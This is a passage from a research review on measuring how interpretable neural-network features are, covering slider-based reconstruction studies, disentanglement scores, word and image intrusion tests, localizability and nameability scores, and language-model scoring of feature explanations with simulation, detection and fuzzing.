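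Part of that last result comes from the semi-supervised model's buttons for choosing the digit, which are not latent features. The model had these in addition to its five sliders. In think-aloud sessions with ten other participants, all of them commented on being able to choose the number.

Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, partly because some people never noticed the buttons. These exclusions make the hardest model look much easier than it was. Among the participants they kept, doubling the number of learned dimensions to ten seemed to matter little, and the share of questions solved was 0.35 with the plain autoencoder and 0.71 with the semi-supervised model. They needed 156 participants to end up with 105, and kept only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder, compared with 88% of those who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised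 model. If everyone excluded had solved nothing, the rates for all participants would be about 0.15 with the autoencoder and 0.62 with the semi-supervised model.

Training left four of the ten dimensions in the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model with little effect, so participants in the think-aloud sessions marked those sliders with notes such as "nothing" or "ignore". Participants' average agreement that they understood many of the dimensions was 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the five-dimensional version, though only five people rated each.

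Participants could also write labels beside the sliders. Four of the plain autoencoder's five sliders received one label each, and the fifth received none. People labeled one of the semi-supervised model's sliders "thickness", "Wide", "width" and "horiz thickness somewhat", and described another as controlling line thickness. The first slider's labels are similar enough to suggest that people noticed the same effect, but someone given only the word "thickness" would not know which of the two sliders to move.

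### Guessing one value from examples

In the simpler task, people judged whether one hidden number in an example's code was low, medium or high, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. In one version they could consult examples of each level, and in another they saw traversals. They answered two questions per dimension and learned after each answer whether it was right.

With examples from Sinelines, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the plain autoencoder, whose features are tangled, and 65% for the ground-truth model, which is built from the true factors. The think-aloud sessions suggest that people scored higher on the autoencoder because they could match the picture to a group of examples without knowing what the number meant. The autoencoder's "high" examples often looked alike, as did its "low" ones. One participant described this matching strategy as "blind trust".

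Some questions about the ground-truth model were also almost impossible to answer from pictures, even for someone who knew exactly what phase and frequency are. A phase near 0 counts as low and a phase near 2π as high, but sin(z₄t) and sin(z₄t + 2π) are the same curve. When the amplitude is close to zero, changing the frequency has no visible effect.

The layout of the images also affected how well people did. On dSprites, people who saw traversals were almost always right about vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, where the figure moved in the same direction as the row of images.

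People's ratings did not reveal any of this. On Sinelines, average agreement with "The dial makes sense" was 3.73 out of 5 for both the autoencoder and the ground-truth model. These problems also matter for networks without a decoder, because researchers often have to test understanding of those networks by asking people to recognise examples.

### Disentanglement scores and human performance

Many researchers skip user studies and instead calculate how closely a code matches the true factors. A code is called disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to a separate factor. One measure of this is the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) explains that, for each factor, MIG compares the two latent numbers that carry the most information about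 it. If the best one removes 70% of the uncertainty about slope and the next best removes 60%, the gap is only 0.10, and someone who wants to change the slope can't rely on a single slider. If the next best removes 5%, the gap is 0.65.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), the disentanglement score measures how well each latent variable captures at most one factor. A program learns to predict every true factor from the latent variables, then calculates how important each variable was to each prediction. The score is 1 if every variable matters for at most one factor, and it falls as a variable's importance spreads across several factors.

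Ross and colleagues calculated both scores for the models that people had tried. In the table, "guessing" is the share of correct answers in the version of the simpler task that included examples.

| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.76 |
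| dSprites, plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 0.61 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| Sinelines, plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.81 |

Both scores put the models in the same order as the completion rates. That is encouraging, but each dataset has only three models, and one of them is perfect by construction. The scores are less useful for predicting how hard people will find a model. The two variational autoencoders have the same DCI, yet people found the one for dSprites nearly as hard as the plain autoencoder and the one for Sinelines about as easy as the ground truth. The think-aloud sessions suggest this is because the Sinelines model had separate sliders for slope and height, while two of the dSprites model's sliders moved the figure diagonally.

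Both scores require the true factors, which rules out handwritten digits and most data that people want explained. Even when the factors are known, a score can be misleading. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) found that an older measure gave almost perfect scores to every model tested on simple shapes, although visual inspection suggested that the models had generally learned only two of the five factors well. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) also found that entangled codes can score highly on common measures.

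*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores on artificial codes with a chosen relation to the factors. For a code that mixed the factors, DCI rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the code grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although the factors remained mixed. This is a particular concern for sparse autoencoders, whose codes are very long.

Joshi and colleagues also question whether a single correct list of factors exists. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance. One person might list all three as factors, while another might leave out voltage because the other two determine it. A code without a separate number for voltage is incomplete under the first list but complete under the second.

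### Succeeding by trial and error

Interactive reconstruction doesn't need a list of factors, but people can sometimes succeed at it without understanding the sliders. When participants in the think-aloud sessions could make no sense of a model, they watched the agreement percentage and moved one slider after another until it stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. The completion rates are reported without a chance level, but a program that moved the sliders the same way could provide an estimate.

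Ross and colleagues consider whether luck could explain their results. A model that can draw only a few images has fewer wrong answers, so random movements should reach the target sooner. The β-TCVAE probably had the narrowest range on handwritten digits, since it rebuilt them least accurately. But people did better with the semi-supervised model, which rebuilt digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, and on Sinelines they did best with the ground-truth model, which can reproduce every curve. Performance also improved most consistently from earlier to later questions with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, which is consistent with people learning what the sliders did. The Sinelines result is more convincing than the digits result, because the semi-supervised model's buttons let people get the digit right before touching a slider.

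The readout can also mislead people who are trying to understand the features. Eight of the ten think-aloud participants who worked with handwritten digits said the percentage did not match how similar the images looked to them.

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) removed the readout because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it and ignored the sliders. They had 138 people recreate faces made by StyleGAN2, using between one and ten sliders, and let them decide when the match was good enough. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, made the result less accurate, and lowered the odds of a higher interpretability rating by 34%. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. Some of the extra actions would be needed even if people understood every slider perfectly, because the target differed from the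 starting face on all of them.

In half of the tasks, five small preview images along each slider showed what moving it would do. With previews, people made fewer movements and were less likely to work through the sliders from top to bottom, but they were not measurably faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly gave people "interaction knowledge", the ability to use a control without necessarily being able to explain it. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels.

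*LatentGandr* repeated the task with 15 students and pictures of wild animals, comparing its local directions with Dang and colleagues' sliders. Both interfaces had eight dimensions. Accuracy was similar, but the local directions took more actions and time. With both interfaces, the students found it somewhat unclear which visual features each control changed. Again, some images looked closer to the target than others that scored better on measured distance.

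### Sliders for text

In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), people used a slider that ran from −100 to 100 to set how strongly a program pushed a chatbot's activations in a chosen direction. The chatbot's output correlated with users' preferences, which is evidence that the steering worked but not that users understood the direction.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, let the model's own variation determine the sliders. Their program has a language model answer the same prompt 30 times, averages the activations from one layer over each answer, and finds up to three directions in which the averages differ most. A second language model compares answers from the two ends of each direction and writes a label of one or two words, such as "Formality". When a writer moves the sliders, the program changes the activation h at each new token to

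h′ = h + ‖h‖ · Σ αₖvₖ

where vₖ is the kth direction, scaled to length 1, and αₖ is the slider's value, between −1.5 and 1.5. A single slider at 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the activation itself.

Sixteen people revised five drafts with these sliders and the same five by typing instructions. Fourteen said the sliders took less effort, but only nine felt more in control with them. The median rating was 5 out of 7 for whether the labels accurately described the changes, and 4.5 for whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. The second rating was not reliably above the midpoint of 4 (p = 0.074). Participants had no target text to match and revised each draft until they were satisfied, so these ratings show how well the labels seemed to fit but don't test whether people could have predicted a slider's effect.

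Thirteen of the 16 people used a view that highlighted what had changed in the text. Mallavarapu and Gu take this as a sign that people checked the labels instead of accepting them. But 11 also used the view when they typed instructions and had no labels to check, so ordinary editing may account for much of the checking.

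## Testing whether people can recognise what a feature responds to

When a network has no decoder that people could control with sliders, researchers usually show them inputs that activate a feature and test whether they can pick out others that do. The network's activations determine which answer is correct, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing the examples look, though it does depend on which wrong answers the researcher offers. In some versions of the test, people have scored above chance without seeing any useful example of what the feature responds to.

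### The word that does not belong

The earliest of these tests comes from research on topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as a set of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics. Nobody chooses the topics in advance, so a topic is a latent feature, much like a number in an autoencoder's code. People find out what a topic represents by reading its most probable words, which for one topic in a model of New York Times articles included "play", "film", "movie" and "theater".

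Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced a test called word intrusion. A program takes the five most probable words in a topic, adds one intruder and shuffles them. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't identify it just by looking for a rare word. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six. The score for topic k is

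MPₖ = (1/S) · Σ 1(iₖₛ = ωₖ)

Here ωₖ is the intruder, iₖₛ is the word that person s chose, and S is the number of people. Each term in the sum is 1 if person s chose the intruder and 0 if they didn't. Eight people judged each topic. In one topic made up mostly of political words, seven of them chose "taxis", which the model had placed in the topic, so the score was at most 1/8.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best but generally did worst in the tests with people. This was early evidence that a model can improve at its task while its features become harder to understand. But the choice of intruders may explain part of the result. The correlated topic model finds topics that tend to occur together, so an intruder could come from a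 closely related topic and be hard to spot even if both topics make sense.

The main alternative to asking people to pick out an intruder is to have them rate a topic, usually on a three-point scale, as *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes. A rating records whether the words seem to belong together, but it has no correct answer to check against, as the choice of an intruder does. Collecting those choices is expensive, and according to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), the cost of human annotation is part of the reason researchers still prefer automated scores.

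### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) developed a similar test for the image classifier Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They tested individual units as features, each of which responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. They averaged a unit's activation over all positions to get one number per image.

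In each trial, a person sees twenty photographs on a screen. Nine on one side activate the unit very weakly, and nine on the other side activate it very strongly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range, and the person has to choose the one that activates the unit strongly. They do this by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beside that photograph, where 3 means they are very confident. There is no time limit, and the program shows the correct answer after every trial. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a trial for one unit in an early layer, where the difference seemed to be between horizontal and vertical stripes, eight of ten people chose correctly.

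Borowski and colleagues also ran trials in which the 18 reference images were synthetic, generated to make the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. Ten people who knew about such networks were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the two photographs in the middle were not enough to work out the answer.

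A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and people new to the subject. When people saw a single strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

Borowski and colleagues designed the test to help participants perform as well as possible, and they warn that less extreme photographs might give different results. A few participants also described a strategy that made some trials trivial. If one of the two photographs obviously belonged with the weakly activating examples, they chose the other, which works even if a person has no idea what the unit detects.

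In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on 767 units from nine image models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model. They scored no higher on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

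The 80% figure applies only to extreme cases. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but chose the two photographs in the middle from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell steeply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th percentile, although a photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 95% of images do. Someone can therefore do well on the standard test and still be unable to predict most of a unit's behaviour.

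One objection is that the weaker photographs may activate the unit for a different reason, which the reference images could not have shown. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the 15 units they plotted came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder test, and a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of image.

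### Comparing neurons with learned directions

If a neuron is polysemantic, its nine strongest images may have nothing in common, and people will find the test hard for that reason. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people do better with directions that combine several neurons. They started with 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer on those images. They then approximated these activations as

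A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

The matrix A has one row per image and one column per neuron. Each of the ten columns of D is a direction, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, serves a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images and compared it with the original neuron.

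Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three experiments and collected 16,835 responses. Each participant did 40 two-choice trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions. The researchers analysed the data from the 392 who passed their checks.

| Experiment | Model | Contrasting images | Learned directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Weakly activating | 83.5% | 78.8% |
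| II | ResNet50 | Weakly activating, from similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16 | Weakly activating, from similar categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Colin and colleagues designed the second experiment to block a shortcut. In one trial of the first experiment, it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common, but the weakly activating images made it obvious that the neuron was not a monkey detector, so a person could answer correctly by avoiding the monkey. For the second experiment, the researchers looked up the categories of the nine strongly activating images and searched the 400 most weakly activating images for nine from the same categories. If there weren't enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words, such as dogs in general instead of one breed. This worked for all but one unit. Both groups of examples now showed similar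 kinds of things, so people had to look for a visual pattern that separated them.

The advantage of learned directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points with this control. If the shortcut had been helping people a great deal, blocking it should have lowered both scores, but the score for learned directions rose slightly. Neither score clearly changed, since the 95% confidence intervals of the two experiments overlap for both neurons and directions. After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly succeeded.

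The result still goes the same way in all three experiments, and the learned directions mattered at least as much to the models' decisions as the neurons did. But the task is easier for the directions in one respect, because a neuron's examples can show every pattern that strongly activates it, while the chosen direction may isolate only the most common one. Explaining the whole neuron would also require understanding the other patterns, which nobody tested.

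The choice between neurons and directions also affects which model looks easier to understand. With neurons, people did about equally well on the two classifiers (76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16). With learned directions, they did better on ResNet50, at 85.1% against 81.5%. Colin and colleagues think this is because ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more neurons. They measured the spread with a formula that gives 1 when a direction uses a single neuron and 0 when it uses all of them equally:

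H(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

With n = 4 neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores (2 − 1)/1 = 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores (2 − 4/2)/1 = 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so a test of single neurons probably understates how well people could understand ResNet50. But the difference is small, and two models are too few to confirm the explanation.

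### Scoring without seeing the feature

A more direct way to check for shortcuts is to remove the information that people are supposed to need. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the two-choice test with units from ResNet-50 and from ViT-B32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal little or nothing about what a unit detects. People should have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 53% on ViT-B32, presumably because they could still see the weakly activating examples and rule out the photograph that resembled them.

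Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B32. But ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B32 is 27 points above its own, so ViT-B32 ranks higher by this measure.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, however. Another common correction divides the gain by the largest gain possible, with a for accuracy and c for the baseline:

(a − c) / (1 − c)

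This gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.53)/0.47 = 0.574 for ViT-B32, essentially a tie. The control is good evidence that the original three-point difference can't be used to rank the models, but it doesn't show that ViT-B32 is easier to understand. The comparison of neurons with learned directions may have a similar problem, because people could be better at ruling out the wrong photograph for one than the other.

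### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then dropped the two-choice format. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. For each photograph in a shared set, they picked the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

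For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

The click gives a localizability score. A program makes a heatmap of the new photograph and finds the percentile p of the clicked point, which is the share of the heatmap with lower values. It also finds the percentile p_μ of the heatmap's average value. The score is

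s = 0.5 − 0.5 · (p_μ − p)/p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

If the average activation is at percentile 0.70, a click on a point at 0.85 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at 0.35 scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25, and a click on the feature's strongest point scores close to 1.

Colin and colleagues state that random clicking gives an average of 0.5 for every feature, but the formula doesn't have this property. Random clicks fall below p_μ with probability p_μ and then score 0.25 on average. Otherwise they average 0.75. The overall average is

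0.25 · p_μ + 0.75 · (1 − p_μ) = 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ

With p_μ at 0.70, this is 0.40. It equals 0.5 only if p_μ is 0.5. A feature that is active in one small spot tends to have a high p_μ, because a few large values pull the average above most of the heatmap. Random clicks therefore score lower on it than on a feature spread across the image, which makes the scores less comparable than intended. This effect lowers scores on concentrated features, so it can't explain why people did better on models that have more of them.

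Another problem with the clicking task is that people tend to look at the main object in a photograph, and someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object might do better than random. Colin and colleagues showed how much uninformative examples can inflate two-choice scores, but they report no similar control for clicks.

The written descriptions give a nameability score. A program cuts a square from each of the nine strongly activating photographs, centred on the point where the feature is most active and covering about a fifth of the image. It uses CLIP to convert the description and the nine squares into lists of numbers that can be compared:

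N = (1/9) · Σ cos(t, cᵢ)

Here t is the description, cᵢ is the ith square, and a higher cosine means a better match. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from a different feature averaged 0.19. The score measures how well a description fits what is visible in the squares, not whether the feature responds to it.

The table gives each model's median localizability and nameability, along with confidence. The last two columns come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), which covers only the clicking task. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs that a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations, labels correctly. Agreement is how often the model and people pick the same odd one out from three different kinds of object, where chance is 33%.

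| Model | Localizability (%) | Nameability | Confidence (1–5) | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 80.0 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |

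Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. Their results clearly support this for DINOv2 and SigLIP. But DINOv3 scores 80.0, almost the same as ViT-S at 80.3, and CLIP scores only slightly lower. For DINOv3 and CLIP, the conclusion therefore depends mostly on the comparison with ViT-B and on small differences in nameability. The choice of features may also favour the supervised models, because the researchers selected features for their importance in classifying photographs, which is what supervised models learn to do.

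### Features that are active in one place

The best predictor of both scores was locality, which is how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it by applying H to the heatmaps, which have one number per pixel. A heatmap with all its activation on one pixel scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0. Across the six models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with nameability. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. This makes sense because a feature active only on a wheel gives people something definite to point at and name, while one active across half a street scene could be responding to many things. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why people found its features so much easier to locate than DINOv2's.

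The way nameability was scored could explain part of this relation. If a feature covers most of an image, a square containing a fifth of the image will leave out much of the feature, and a correct description may not match what the square shows. When Colin and colleagues calculated the scores with whole images, the two supervised models at the top swapped places and the rest of the order stayed the same, so the squares are probably not the main reason for the relation.

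Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect, expecting units with concentrated activations to be easier for people, but the correlation between accuracy and the local contrast of the activations was weak, ranging from −0.24 to 0.14 depending on the model. The two results may be compatible, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units within a model, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six models. The test Zimmermann and colleagues used also didn't require people to say where in the image the pattern was, so concentrated activations may have been less useful.

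With only six models, it's hard to tell which of their properties matters. Models' agreement with people's odd-one-out choices also predicted localizability, with a correlation of 0.84, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement may vary together with locality. They also report that performance on other tasks is unrelated to interpretability, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between nameability and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which is strong but not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). A larger set of models might show that better performance comes with less understandable features.

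### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, but they were worst at locating them. DINOv2's localizability was 71, the lowest of the six models.

The comparison is slightly indirect because people rated their confidence after writing descriptions, not after clicking. But DINOv2 also came fifth out of six on nameability, which was measured in the same task as confidence. Calculated from the table, the rank correlation between confidence and nameability is about 0.26 for all six models and 0.7 without DINOv2. Confidence was therefore a fair guide for most of the models but very misleading for one, and a reader could not have identified that one from the ratings alone. The average ratings were also close together, between 3.38 and 3.68, so a reader could not have learned much from them.

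Confidence in a single answer can be more informative, depending on the explanation. In the two-choice test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that when the examples were photographs, people were right more often when they were more confident, for almost every model. With synthetic images, this was true of at most two models, so people had little sense of which units they had understood.

People's general impressions of synthetic images were also a poor guide to how well they could use them. Borowski and colleagues asked people to rate how intuitive these images were as explanations, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged close to neutral, even though the same people went on to score well above chance with such images. After the experiment, the ratings rose significantly for only one of the three units.

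### Finding the intruder in text

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted word intrusion to the features of sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. A person reads five passages of 32 tokens each and tries to pick out the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Highlighting marks the tokens that activate the feature, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. For a feature that responds to units of measurement, the activating passages might mention amounts such as 2,000 kg of steel, 10 tons of wheat and 2 g of sand, while the intruder is about walking a dog.

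People found the intruder 64% of the time, averaged over 105 features. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The four activating passages in each set came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. People were right 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth, and less often for weaker activations, though still well above chance. This test drew passages from every level of activation, unlike the image test, so the 64% average better reflects a feature's ordinary behaviour than the 80% for image models does.

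The two raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They knew how the test worked and had experience with this kind of feature, so other readers would probably do worse. They also saw 10 to 20 sets of passages for a typical feature, though they mixed the features up to limit what they could learn from one set to the next. On a smaller group of 40 features, their scores had a correlation of 0.87. This shows that two experts find the same features easy, but it doesn't show that a newcomer would.

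The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.83. Another comparison in the same paper gives a correlation of 0.75 between people and a language model. Either figure would make a language model useful for sorting features into easier and harder ones. People generally scored higher than the model, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to notice.

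They also used a language model to test whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different strength level. If the feature detected one thing and was either on or off, the levels would look alike and the model would pick the odd passage by chance, about 20% of the time. It found a weak passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, using the strongest and weakest levels. This is probably because strongly activating passages share an obvious theme and weakly activating ones are more mixed, so a weak passage stands out among strong ones but not the other way round.

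### Understanding a feature without naming it

Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can distinguish inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if it has no short description. Their practical reason is that a test based on labels also measures the quality of the label. If a language model saw too few examples or had poor instructions, it may write a bad label for a clear feature, and the feature will look uninterpretable. In everyday life, too, most people can recognise a friend's voice on the phone but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

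The results are compatible with this view but give it little direct support. The raters did not have to name the features, so most of their correct answers may have been on features they could easily have named. A better test would look for features where people reliably find the intruder but can't write a description that others can use. The closest evidence in the paper is the correlation between human intruder scores and scores based on written labels. It was only 0.48 when a language model used the label to judge whether a whole passage activated the feature, but 0.77 when the model judged highlighted tokens. Features that people recognise but nobody has described well could lower the first figure, but the gap between the two figures shows that the scoring method also has a large effect.

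Colin and colleagues treat pointing at a feature (localizability) and describing it (nameability) as separate abilities, and expected some features to be easy to locate but hard to describe. Across their six models, however, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84. The correlation compares only the models' overall scores, so individual features could still score high on one and low on the other.

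A stronger reason for caution is that people can find an intruder with only a rough idea of the feature. Suppose someone thinks the feature for units of measurement responds to any number. They will still correctly pick the passage about the dog as the intruder. Their mistake would show only if the intruder contained a number without a unit, such as a year, and a randomly chosen passage often won't. If they had to describe the feature instead, they would write "numbers", and someone else could test that description on a year and find the error.

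Whether recognition is enough also depends on the reader's task. A person who sorts new inputs by their resemblance to earlier ones may never need to name the feature. But an auditor who suspects that a bank's model uses the distance between a shop and the customer's home has to put that suspicion into words before the bank can check it.

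## Scoring written explanations with language models instead of people

One person can write a label for a feature and another can test it on new inputs, but no research group can pay people to do this for millions of features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to both write and score labels for the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Their employer, OpenAI, released the label and score for every neuron.

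OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the work, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, that the vast majority of these first labels scored poorly and that even GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on every mention of a concept and on nothing else, and found high error rates even among the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident. Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now routinely use machine scores to compare autoencoders and labelling methods.

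### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The score that Bills and colleagues introduced is called simulation. A language model reads the label, but not the activations, and predicts how active the feature is on every token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values over all the tokens together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

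Here a is the true activation of a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the true values for four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 2, 6 and 0. Both averages are 2, the top of the fraction is 32, and the bottom is √(48 × 24), or 33.9, so the correlation r is 0.94. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged. A label that doesn't help predict the activations gives an r of about 0.

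Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper methods, and two of them, detection and fuzzing, are now standard. In detection, the scoring model reads the label and a plain passage and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the tokens carry marks, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. For both, one can use balanced accuracy:

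BA = ½ · (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

Averaging the two shares matters because test sets are often lopsided. On Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels, a typical fuzzing run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the chance level. Some studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. Chance is also 0.5 for AUC.

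Here is an example of a fuzzing item for the units-of-measurement feature, with invented activations. In "The truck carried 10 tons of wheat", the feature's activation is 8 on "tons", 2 on "10", 1 on "wheat" and 0 elsewhere. Neuronpedia's software marks every token that reaches 30% of the passage's highest activation. The threshold here is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so only "tons" is marked. Given the explanation "units of measurement" and the passage with "tons" marked, the scorer should answer "yes".

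The second passage, "She walked the dog before breakfast", doesn't activate the feature, but the software still has to mark some tokens. It marks the average number of active tokens per activating passage, rounded up. If that number is three, it might mark "walked", "dog" and "breakfast", and the scorer should answer "no". A scorer that accepts 18 of the 20 activating passages and rejects four of the five non-activating ones gets ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

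Labels can fail by covering too much or too little. EleutherAI, which developed Delphi, a widely used program for labelling and scoring features, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers a bus stop, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". According to EleutherAI, simulation tends to score broad labels too highly. Detection can do the same if the passages where the feature doesn't activate come from random text, because few of them will contain "stop".

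### Scoring well without reading the label

The two passages in the worked example have one mark and three marks, so a program could tell them apart by counting. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested this kind of rule on 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating passages had 3.6, because weakly active tokens get no marks in activating passages but raise the count for non-activating ones. A rule that answered "no" whenever a passage had the standard number of marks for a non-activating one reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

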